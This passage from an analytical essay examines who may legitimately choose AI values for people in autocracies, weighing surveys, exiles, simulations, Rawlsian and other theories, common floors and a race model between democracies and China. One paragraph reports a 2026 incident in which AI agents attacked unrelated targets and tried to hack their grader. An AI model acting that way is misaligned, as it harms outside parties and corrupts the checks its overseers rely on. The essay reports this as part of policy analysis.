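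The nearest equivalent on AI that included people in a closed autocracy, Saudi Arabia, is a forum that Meta commissioned from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2024. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how far AI agents should remember their users, act without waiting for instructions and behave like people. They were fairly open to these behaviors as long as users understood what the agent was doing and could control it. So ordinary people in Saudi Arabia can deliberate about how AI should behave, at least on questions like these, but the forum didn't test whether they could discuss what an agent should write about the king. Meta also chose the questions and was free to disregard the answers.

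### Exiles and the diaspora

People who have left can raise subjects that Mara can't, though not always freely, since some governments threaten the relatives who stayed behind. Their weak point is a lack of authorisation from the people they speak for. Tibetans in exile have done more than most exiles to address this by electing the leader of their own administration. About 64,000 of them voted in 2021, but the more than six million Tibetans living in China couldn't take part. The number of voters was equal to only about 1% of the population the leader is often taken to speak for.

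Foreign listeners may accept an exile as a spokesperson when people at home would not. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Ahmed Chalabi, who had spent most of his life abroad, convinced many American officials that he spoke for Iraqis. In the parliamentary election of December 2005, his party won no seats. In Saward's terms, his claim to represent Iraqis had succeeded with the wrong audience. An AI company in California could make the same mistake, because exiles who speak good English and agree with its staff are the easiest to find.

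Exiles are more useful for describing life in their home country than for representing its people. They can tell a developer which words the censors block, which polite phrases people use to hint at criticism, and which kinds of questions get people into trouble. Others can check much of this, but they can't easily check an exile's claim that "the people" want a particular rule.

### Civil society groups

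Independent groups often know about harms that a general survey would miss. In China, the organisation Yirenping campaigned from 2006 against employers who turned away people with hepatitis B, which affected tens of millions. In 2010 the government banned employers from testing job applicants for hepatitis B. Yirenping had no mandate from the people it helped, but its claim to speak for them was easy to believe because they brought it their cases. Police raided its Beijing office in 2015.

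A developer who looks for such groups today may find only the ones that survived. Closed autocracies also have organisations that look independent but belong to the state or the ruling party, such as the All-China Women's Federation. These can know a lot about people's daily problems but be unable to contradict the leadership.

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to hold international organisations to account, none of which requires an election. For example, funders can withhold money, courts can impose penalties, and other organisations can criticise bad work. Most of these would give Mara little control over a group that spoke for her. A foreign foundation could cut the group's budget and her government could close it, but she could at most refuse to cooperate.

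Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, offer another reason to listen to such groups. They argue that people who bear more of the harm from AI, such as content moderators and speakers of neglected languages, should have more say over it, whatever their country or culture. This would help find people whom a national average hides. But someone still has to decide who bears the most harm, and Zhang and Lu don't test a procedure for doing so. Where a government uses AI to watch its critics, the people most exposed to harm also have the most reason not to come forward.

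### AI developers and simulated citizens

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so it claims to act for Mara too, even if she lives in a country where it doesn't offer ChatGPT. In that case she can't hold OpenAI to account by leaving, as a customer could. If she uses a chatbot from her own country, she can switch to another local one, but the same regulator supervises both. Developers can at least provide Mansbridge's weaker kind of accountability by publishing their rules, with reasons, in languages that the people affected can read.

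A developer could also use a language model to simulate Mara's answers, so that no one has to risk answering honestly. Researchers describe a person to the model (for example, a 34-year-old woman with a degree and an office job in the capital), prompt it to answer a survey as she would, and repeat this for thousands of invented citizens.

Simulations have worked best for Americans who told researchers a great deal about themselves. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews, and the model predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But if researchers could interview Mara frankly for two hours, they could ask her directly what she thinks about censorship and wouldn't need a simulation.

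Models do worse when given only a short description. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT came close to the average answers in an American election survey, but its answers varied too little from person to person. They also changed with the wording of the prompt and the month the team ran it. Yao Qu and Jue Wang compared several countries in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation* (2024) and found that ChatGPT imitated Americans better than people elsewhere.

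Training on foreign surveys narrows the gap. Yong Cao and colleagues (2025) adjusted models with data from the World Values Survey, and the models' predictions improved even for countries left out of the training. The models still did poorly on questions that weren't in their training data, which would include most questions about how an AI should behave. Today's models are stronger than those in any of these tests and may well do better.

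A stronger model wouldn't remove the main obstacle, which is that researchers need true answers to check the simulation against. A simulation that reproduced exactly what Chinese people tell interviewers about their trust in the central government would score perfectly but, if Nicholson and Huang's list experiment is right, be off by 14 points. The shortage of variation makes this worse for Mara in particular, because if most women of her age and education praise censorship in surveys, the model will probably have her praise it too.

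Zhang and Lu warn that when researchers treat a group as a fixed set of preferences, its members become "objects of representration rather than epistemic agents", meaning that others describe them but don't learn from them. Simulation takes this to an extreme, because Mara can't dispute answers if she doesn't know someone has given them in her name. Simulation is probably safest when used to prepare real surveys, for example by finding confusing questions before people have to answer them.

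### Putting the candidates together

Each candidate lacks something, and consulting all of them improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of people in Mara's country privately want an assistant to help with political satire, but only 30% dare to say so. A survey finds 30%. A model trained on such surveys also gives 30%, and so do the licensed organisations when the developer asks what their members think. These three sources agree because the same fear has distorted all of them. If 90% of exiles want help with satire, averaging the four sources gives 45%, and adding a second survey with the same result would lower the average to 42%.

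It makes more sense to give each candidate work it can do. Exiles and independent groups can suggest questions and possible answers that people at home would not dare to raise. A random sample of people at home can then respond as privately as possible, with a list experiment for the questions that are dangerous to answer. If exiles and people at home agree on, for example, whether children should be able to form attachments to a chatbot, the developer can be fairly confident in the answer. If they disagree about satire, an honest report would give both figures and explain why the truth could lie between them.

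Having several spokespeople instead of one does not increase accountability if the people they speak for can't remove any of them. An AI developer could come closer to accountability by publishing what it believes people in a country want, in their language, inviting anonymous objections, and promising to reconsider by a fixed date. This would give some people a chance to respond, but their government could block the page or flood it with its own objections.

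Leaving the government out also has a drawback. Exiles, researchers and a foreign company might together produce a fair account of what Mara's compatriots want, but they couldn't make any developer in her country follow it. It would apply only to foreign models, which she may not be able to use legally.

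## What would make a choice of values legitimate

Suppose a foreign company obtains a fair account of what Mara's compatriots want from an AI assistant and builds one to match. Even if the assistant has good values and many happy users, someone could still question the company's legitimacy, meaning its right to make a decision that binds others.

A decision can be correct without being legitimate. If an engineer secretly changed a chatbot so that it stopped flattering people, the change might be an improvement, but nobody would have authorized it. An elected parliament, by contrast, can have the authority to pass a bad AI law.

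Social scientists often call an institution legitimate when people accept that it has the right to rule, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the word this way. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, separate this acceptance from the right itself. They point out that people who argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate aren't arguing about how many others think it is. The distinction matters even more in an autocracy, where fear makes acceptance hard to measure and the government can produce it by controlling the press.

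Legitimacy also gives people a reason to follow rules they dislike, just as someone who joins a club has a reason to follow even its silly rules. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions to make any progress towards it.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue that nobody can now meet even this lower bar for AI:

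1. Anyone who imposes values on people through powerful AI needs their authorisation.
2. People can authorise a choice only if they can speak freely and have an equal say.
3. Most of the world's people can do neither.
4. So nobody can now make a worldwide choice of values for AI that is legitimate for most people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs qualifying.

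Whether an AI system imposes values on people depends on what alternatives they have. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop, it coerces him no more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, whoever set its values is coercing him. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, doesn't feel it is unjust that the Taliban have no influence over today's chatbots, because he regards them as private products. He would reconsider if AI came to run society. Gabriel similarly suggests that less powerful systems may not need public endorsement, while those that make national or international decisions may.

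One chatbot among many therefore needs less authorisation than a system people can't avoid. But alternatives help only if they differ. One regulator supervises every chatbot in Mara's country, so most of the coercion comes from her government. A foreign chatbot would give her more freedom if she could reach it. Alternatives also do little for people who aren't users, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI.

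The demand for an equal say is probably too strong. A Brazilian has little claim to an equal vote on how an AI tutor should teach in Turkmen schools. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) discusses this problem in the work of the philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose theory implies that equal votes can't make a law legitimate when people have very unequal stakes in it.

People can also authorise decisions indirectly. Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* gives the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors humanitarian law because states gave it that task in the Geneva Conventions. An AI body could get its authority in the same way, provided the people who first delegated that authority were free to refuse.

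A choice of values is harder to make legitimate without free speech. A private survey can show what people think, but answering a question isn't the same as agreeing to be bound by the result. And if people have never heard the case against a rule, their agreement to it means less.

Steingrüber and Baum raise a deeper problem with any democratic procedure. Its rules already contain values, such as the equality of voters, that some people may reject. If those values need democratic approval too, that approval needs another procedure, which also contains values, and so on. They see this as a problem defenders of democracy have to answer, not as a refutation of democracy. It doesn't help autocrats, since their procedures also rest on values that people can reject.

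The claim that most people lack free speech and a say is false if any multiparty election counts as a say. It is true if elections must also be fair and speech reasonably free, since 74% of people live in autocracies, or a smaller majority if India counts as a democracy. The claim also understates the problem, because people in democracies haven't authorised AI's values either. No electorate has voted on what ChatGPT should tell people about abortion, though people in democracies do have the important advantage that they could elect a parliament that regulates chatbots.

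The sceptic's conclusion therefore also applies to leaving the choice to companies. Erman and Furendal grant that AI companies have expertise and market power, but nobody has authorised the companies to decide for others, and when they help make rules they represent only themselves. A company also cannot avoid choosing, because a model that refuses every political question still reflects a choice about values. The argument shows that no available choice is fully authorised, but some could still have a much better claim to legitimacy than others.

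### The consent of states

Governments could agree on values for AI by treaty, as they do on trade rules. Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent isn't enough to make such a choice legitimate. Many governments violate their citizens' rights and aren't legitimate themselves, so when they consent, "there is no legitimacy to transfer". Defenders of state consent reply that it protects weak countries from strong ones, but requiring every state's consent also gives tyrannies a veto. Buchanan and Keohane add that powerful states are usually more dangerous to weak ones when they act outside international institutions than when they act within them.

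Counting only the consent of democracies is better, but it still has problems. A small democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent isn't entirely voluntary. Voters also have little control over international officials. Democratic governments answer to their own citizens, who may care little about foreigners. Because democracies tend to be richer, giving them control could harm the world's poorest people.

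Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights. They see no prospect of replacing state consent with a global democracy, because there is no worldwide public that regularly debates common problems. A pact among democracies could therefore have a good claim to bind their own AI companies, but Mara wouldn't have authorised it, even if those companies' products reached her.

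### Decent peoples without democracy

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that some non-democratic societies deserve recognition as equals. *International Toleration* (Tan, 2005) explains the argument Rawls made in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Rawls imagined representatives of liberal peoples choosing rules for international relations without knowing how large or rich their own people were. They would agree to keep treaties, fight only in self-defence and honour human rights, among other principles.

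Rawls then argued that certain non-liberal peoples, whom he called "decent", would accept the same principles. A decent people doesn't give its members equal political rights or full freedom of expression, but it is peaceful and protects their lives, security and subsistence. He thought liberal peoples should not only leave such a society alone but also treat it as a member in good standing. On this view, a decent people could choose the values of its own AI with as much right as a liberal democracy such as Denmark.

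Rawls's categories are ideal types, but Tan names the constitutions of Singapore, Jordan and Kuwait, and possibly Saudi Arabia's, as close examples. Rawls also required a decent government to consult the groups in its society, let their members dissent at some stage, and give them a sincere reply. Mara's country fails this test, because she praises censorship out of fear. A government might qualify as decent without competitive elections, but not if it frightens people out of objecting, so Rawls's theory is least able to justify the choices of the most repressive autocracies.

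Tan thinks Rawls tolerates too much. Liberals value toleration because it protects individuals, but a liberal who accepts a decent society as an equal also has to accept its restrictions on individuals. Tan had already argued in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples* (1998) that a non-liberal society differs from a non-liberal view within a liberal society. Someone who leaves a strict church in Norway is still protected by Norwegian law, while a dissident in a non-liberal state may have no such protection.

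Other critics object that Rawls looks down on non-liberal peoples. Yusheng Tan (2024) argues that his scheme puts them in an inferior position. The international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi worries that the scheme turns people who think differently into enemies of humanity. Kok-Chor Tan replies that Rawls condemns "outlaw" states for rejecting principles that decent non-liberal peoples also accept. He adds that judging a society is different from intervening in it. On that view, foreigners could call a country's AI rules unjust without using force or sanctions to change them.

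### Principles that everyone could accept

Another approach is to ask what people would have good reason to accept, whether or not anyone can ask them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed an influential version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Suppose a rule required chatbots to report users' political questions to the police. Mara could reasonably reject it because she could lose her freedom, and her rulers' wish to stay in power isn't as good a reason for the rule. This argument works even if she never says anything publicly.

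But someone else has to make the argument for Mara and decide what is reasonable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised a similar idea by arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. The test can show that a rule treats Mara fairly, but not that she has authorised anyone to impose it.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that everyone might agree on too little. Almost anyone could accept a rule against helping to make nerve gas, but people disagree about how an assistant should describe the status of Taiwan. So the developer would have to add rules that not everyone agrees on.

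### Good results and rule by the able

Some people think good results can justify a ruler's authority. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends a version of this view in *The China Model* (2015). He describes an ideal in which people elect local leaders, mid-level governments experiment with policies, and officials reach the top through examinations and good performance. He argues that such officials may govern a large country better than elected politicians, who must think about the next election. China's enormous reduction in poverty gives the argument some support.

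That success is weaker evidence that officials know whether an assistant should help with satire, since they have a stake in the answer. Leaders also decide what counts as merit, so they can reward loyalty instead. If results get worse, censorship can hide the decline, and nobody can vote the leaders out. Bell recognises that the system has a legitimacy problem and suggests a referendum could help solve it. But a referendum would show real consent only if opponents could campaign freely, which would require leaders to give up some of the control Bell defends.

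Experts on ethics could claim authority over AI in a similar way. Steingrüber and Baum point out that moral uncertainty doesn't automatically disqualify them, because philosophers have proposed rules for acting under it. One rule gives each option the score

sum over all moral views of (probability that the view is right × how good it rates the option)

and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose an expert panel is 60% confident in a view that rates help with satire at 10 and 40% confident in one that rates it at −20. Both views rate refusal at 0. Helping scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so the assistant should refuse. If the panel were 70% confident in the first view, helping would score +1 and the assistant should help. The rule makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't establish who should set the probabilities and ratings.

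Supporters of democracy can appeal to results too. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about voters who choose independently between a right and a wrong answer. If each has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. But if censorship lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the larger group is right only about 2% of the time. State media can also lead many people to make the same mistake, so their votes are no longer independent. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem also works for a panel of experts. They also say it assumes moral questions have correct answers, which people who stress moral uncertainty may doubt.

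### Minimum standards

Buchanan and Keohane propose standards for legitimacy that an institution can meet to varying degrees. They had bodies such as the WTO in mind, but their standards can be adapted to whoever chooses an AI's values.

| Standard | What it requires of an institution | A possible test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | It doesn't persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery | The model doesn't help officials to torture or enslave people |
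| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much better | Wider consultation at a similar cost wouldn't produce much better rules |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures | Released models follow the developer's published rules |
| Broad transparency | Outsiders can get the information they need to challenge its decisions, its goals and whom it answers to | Outsiders can see the rules, reasons and test results, and can dispute whom the developer consults |

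The better an institution meets the first three standards, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Transparency helps outsiders check how well it meets them. If an institution persistently withholds the information needed for this, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate.

They also stress that accountability to the wrong people isn't enough. The World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, but not to the people its policies affected. An AI company can likewise be accountable to its investors and paying customers without being accountable to Mara.

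OpenAI does better by these standards than a company that keeps its rules secret, though it admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. China publishes its AI standard too, but people there can't safely campaign for different values. The comparison shows governments and companies what they could improve, which the sceptical argument alone doesn't. But it relies on journalists, campaigners and other outsiders to use the information, and in Mara's country the government can silence them.

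### Who chose the method

A developer could consult many people and still control the result through earlier decisions. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* offers a framework for finding these decisions, called COMAL (criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy). In its collective alignment project, for example, OpenAI decided what to treat as people's values (criteria), whom to ask (origin), how to record their views (measurement) and how to turn those views into proposed rules (aggregation). OpenAI also approved the final text, so its claim to legitimacy rests mostly on its own judgement.

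Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, distinguishes choosing values from deciding who may choose them and how. She warns that companies could use a little diversity to disguise an approach that follows one set of values. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) similarly distinguishes variety in a model's answers from shared control over how developers frame questions, combine answers and handle appeals. For example, a user could receive five political opinions from a chatbot and still have no way to object that all five leave out her own.

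### Letting each country decide

If nobody has the right to choose values for the whole world, it may seem best to let each country choose its own. China's government took a version of this view in its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), calling on AI providers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, and said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system.

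One serious position is that each country should choose the values of its AI. American companies set the rules for many of the world's most popular chatbots, and people in Vietnam or Nigeria can't vote out those companies' managers. Many countries also remember colonial rulers who justified their power by calling their own values universal. But the case for national choice depends on peoples having a right to govern themselves, on governments speaking for their peoples, and on the effects of a country's AI staying within its borders.

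Few people would reject self-government in principle. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, recognises the right of all peoples to determine their political status freely. But the right belongs to peoples, not governments, and many states contain several peoples. A national rule for AI could override the wishes of the Kurds in Iran or the Tibetans in China just as a worldwide rule could.

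Autocracies have a much weaker claim to speak for their people than democracies do. Where voters can remove a government, its AI laws carry some of the voters' authority. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends law as a source of rules for AI partly because legitimate, publicly accountable institutions make it. This reason fails where rulers answer to nobody, even if many people sincerely support them. These rulers' claim to speak for the people is stronger on practical matters, since an assistant that helps with a contract needs to know the local law, whoever made it. It is weakest for rules that protect the government from criticism.

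Some of a country's choices about AI are unlikely to harm foreigners, such as what an AI tutor should teach about the country's own poets. But Chinese open-weight models can carry political preferences into products that developers build abroad. China's own principle would count against exporting a model that promotes the Chinese government's political views to foreigners, and it would also restrict an American company that exported its own politics. The principle can't justify a country in allowing its models to help with biological weapons, because the victims could live anywhere.

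National choice therefore has its strongest case on domestic questions in countries where people can object.

### More than one answer within a country

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI should serve people with different values, and that treating disagreement as noise hides real differences. Their case for variety doesn't rely on governments. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, describe the roadmap's three kinds of pluralism: a model can present the range of reasonable views, give each answer as often as people in a population hold it, or adopt a particular viewpoint on request.

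Presenting reasonable views would help Mara, unless the people who define "reasonable" exclude criticism of her government. Copying the answers of her country's population would reproduce the opinions that people state out of fear. A model that adopts a viewpoint on request would suit her best if she could use it privately, but her government could also impose one viewpoint on everyone.

Masley would prefer that communities with very different beliefs have their own powerful models, and *Model Plurality* also argues for many different models instead of more variety within one. Separate models would reduce the coercion that Steingrüber and Baum describe. But *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely. Having many models delays the question of who makes those decisions but doesn't answer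 it.

### A common floor

One compromise is to set minimum rules for every model and allow local variation beyond them. Even supporters of pluralism accept some limits; Sorensen and colleagues, for example, allow for safety restrictions.

Kazeev and Phan want these limits to come first. They argue that majorities often hold values AI shouldn't promote. In one set of surveys they cite, about 30% of adults worldwide thought bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. The problem extends beyond poor countries and autocracies, since 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

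Their floor makes competence the goal, meaning that the model solves the user's problem, but requires it to be accurate, honest and lawful in doing so. By "lawful" they mean that it should not undermine predictable and impartial rules, for example by helping someone pay a bribe. Above the floor, a model can adapt its language and manners to local custom and vary its advice on real trade-offs, such as how much weight to give family duty in choosing a job.

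Kazeev and Phan distinguish censorship laws that require a model to omit information from those that require it to state falsehoods. A model may follow a law that requires an omission, as the European "right to be forgotten" sometimes does, if the developer interprets the law narrowly and discloses it. If a government requires a falsehood, the developer must either obey and fail to meet the floor or leave the market. Calling the dissident Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist would break the rule on accuracy, but a model that refused to discuss him and disclosed the legal restriction could pass. This floor would therefore still leave Mara with a lot of censorship.

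It also provides little guidance on equality. Kazeev and Phan want models to reject caste segregation, but a landlord could ask a model to help keep out tenants of another caste without asking it to lie. The model should refuse if this is illegal, but none of their four standards clearly rules out helping where it is legal.

Human rights law could fill some of these gaps. It forbids caste discrimination, and the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information, though it allows restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security. More than 170 states have joined the covenant, including Russia and Iran. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not joined. The covenant binds states, not companies, and developers would have to decide how its general language applies to particular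 requests. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, the signatures of repressive governments can't by themselves make it legitimate, though they do make it harder for those governments to call its content foreign.

The charge that every floor reflects one culture was already being made in 1947, when the American Anthropological Association warned the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights against writing down only the values of Western Europe and America. The drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, and no country voted against the declaration in 1948. But eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

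Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but reply that its standards refer to something outside people's preferences. A claim about vaccines is accurate or inaccurate regardless of where the person checking it grew up. This is a good defence of accuracy, but it doesn't work for rights, since no measurement can prove that people ought to be free to criticise their rulers.

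A better defence of free speech is that people need it to challenge the other rules, including the floor. Someone who thinks the floor is too Western can say so only if others let them speak. Tomas might still reject free speech because he believes open criticism brings chaos. The floor would bind him against his will, although he would remain free to argue for changing it. Buchanan and Keohane's list of least disputed rights avoids most of this conflict, but it doesn't include free speech. Protecting Mara therefore requires overruling some people who sincerely disagree, because a floor that almost everyone accepts would do little for her.

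### Choices that people can reverse

Reversible choices seem to need less authorisation than permanent ones. Buchanan and Keohane offer their standards only "for the time being" and expect institutions to revise even their goals. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish numbered versions of the floor with reasons, so that people can contest them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a training process that developers can update without repeatedly retraining large models, so that a model doesn't lock in the values of one moment. If Mara's country becomes freer, its people could replace rules that others made without them.

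A developer with a temporary rule claims less power than one with a permanent rule, which weakens the sceptic's case. But someone has to be able to change the rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that the choice of participants, questions and voting method affects whose values count, and that an unrepresentative result could appear democratic. If the same company or government controls each review, people who had no say the first time may have none later.

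Some choices are also hard to undo. A developer can change a chatbot's tone next month, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It makes sense to ask for more authorisation before a step like that, and to be most cautious where a mistake could kill people.

Even a rule for AI behaviour that is easy to change can influence the people who later review it. If children in an autocracy spend ten years with an assistant that never criticises the government, they may sincerely vote to keep that rule. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the assistant explain the arguments against its own rules, but many autocracies would not allow such an assistant.

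## Whether AI built outside a shared agreement is a danger

A government that won't allow such an assistant can still build its own model, adapt an open-weight one, or buy one from a company that follows its orders. People who want worldwide rules for AI's values often call such systems unaligned and assume they are dangerous. But "unaligned" can mean that a system disobeys its developer, serves rulers against the people they rule, or follows values outside a shared agreement. Any of these can happen without the other two.

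### Three ways to be unaligned

An AI can disobey its developer even when the developer is a company in a free country that publishes its rules. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He adds that other companies, including his own, Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. No ruler gained anything from the Hugging Face incident, and a worldwide agreement on values wouldn't have prevented it, because the agents weren't doing what their own developer wanted.

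An AI system that works as its users intend can still be used for repression. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of six AI systems, including one that police in Xinjiang use to combine data about residents and pick out supposed threats. As far as anyone knows, that system does what the police want. A shared agreement might not rule out this use. If all governments agreed that each could use AI for national security as it saw fit, the police could keep to the agreement and still arrest dissidents.

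A country could also reject a shared agreement without harming anyone. Suppose nearly every state agreed that AI assistants must not discuss assisted dying, and Swiss voters chose in a referendum to have one that explains it. The Swiss assistant would do as its developer intended, and it wouldn't help anyone oppress the Swiss.

No binding worldwide agreement on AI's values exists, so every model in use today, including ChatGPT and Claude, follows values set without one. That alone can't make a system dangerous. The danger depends much more on whether the system also disobeys, represses people or harms foreigners. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, an AI that never disobeys would also obey police who want to track protesters.

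### The argument for staying ahead

Many people in the United States think democracies should build powerful AI before autocracies do. Their argument has four premises:

1. States outside any agreement will build powerful AI.
2. Their AI will be less safe than that of democracies, or will serve worse ends.
3. A lead for democracies reduces this danger.
4. The reduction is worth the extra risk that comes from hurrying.

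Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended versions of this argument in three essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and then offer the benefits to countries that joined it. He wrote the second essay in January 2025 to defend export controls, after DeepSeek's cheap model had startled investors. He told ChinaTalk that people new to the subject were misreading the model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents the third, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), as a warning of civilisation-level damage. According to Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, the third essay compares selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

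By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to help build its successors and safety work can't keep up. But he still wanted to stay ahead of China, and wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports.

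Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, reaches a similar position in *The Bitter Struggle* (2026). He thinks AI could help autocrats by strengthening surveillance and censorship. According to GZERO Media, he wants the United States to stay ahead of China without letting the technology concentrate too much power in companies or the state.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It claims that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also argues that a long lead would itself improve safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate.

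Anthropic stands to gain if Washington accepts the argument. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. That is a reason to look for support from people who don't compete with Chinese companies, though it doesn't refute Amodei.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, at least for China, whose AI companies are months behind the leading ones. Most other autocracies can only adapt or buy AI built elsewhere. The other three premises need more support.

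### A race in numbers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. It works like this:

- Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
- Safety costs speed. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first.
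- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The laggard will hold back as long as

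s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ / e, or full safety if Δ / e exceeds 1. The remaining risk of disaster is 1 − Δ / e.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A bigger lead makes the race safer, as the third premise says. But halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, and only the laggard's enmity counts in this calculation. Suppose export controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but made China dread an American victory twice as much, raising its enmity, e, from 0.4 to 0.8. The risk would rise from 50% to about 63%.

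Extra competitors also raise the risk. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk. Two teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would settle on a 50% risk, because neither could tell how far it had to cut corners to win.

These percentages come from assumptions that make the mathematics easy, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, safety only slows a team down, although in reality customers may prefer a reliable product. One winner takes everything, whereas several companies could have dangerous systems at once. Laggards can't copy the leader, as real ones do through published methods and distillation. The teams can't inspect each other or sign a treaty, and everyone knows exactly how much risk they are running. The model also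 leaves out repression, since an AI that obeys a tyrant counts as safe.

A newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, fills some of these gaps. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains, the model allows the harm from losing control to outweigh the benefit of winning, and allows the players to doubt whether there is a prize at all. Depending on the values chosen for the model, both sides pause, both race, both would pause if they could trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The article places Amodei's September essay in the last of these scenarios. It adds that, in the model, greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from racing, but a shortage of chips does not.

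Neither model settles whether hurrying is worth the risk, but a made-up example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose democracies have a 50% chance of getting powerful AI first if nobody hurries, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If they race, their chance rises to 80%, but the risk rises to 20%. Count a safe future led by democracies as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a safe future led by an autocracy as v. Then:

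- Not racing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.45 + 0.45v.
- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v.

Racing is better only if v is below about 0.66. If haste raised the risk of catastrophe to 30%, v would have to be below about 0.35. So the fourth premise relies heavily on the second. Anyone willing to run a substantial extra risk of catastrophe to win has to believe that an autocracy's victory would be very bad, even if its AI worked as intended.

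### Why presume that Chinese AI would be worse?

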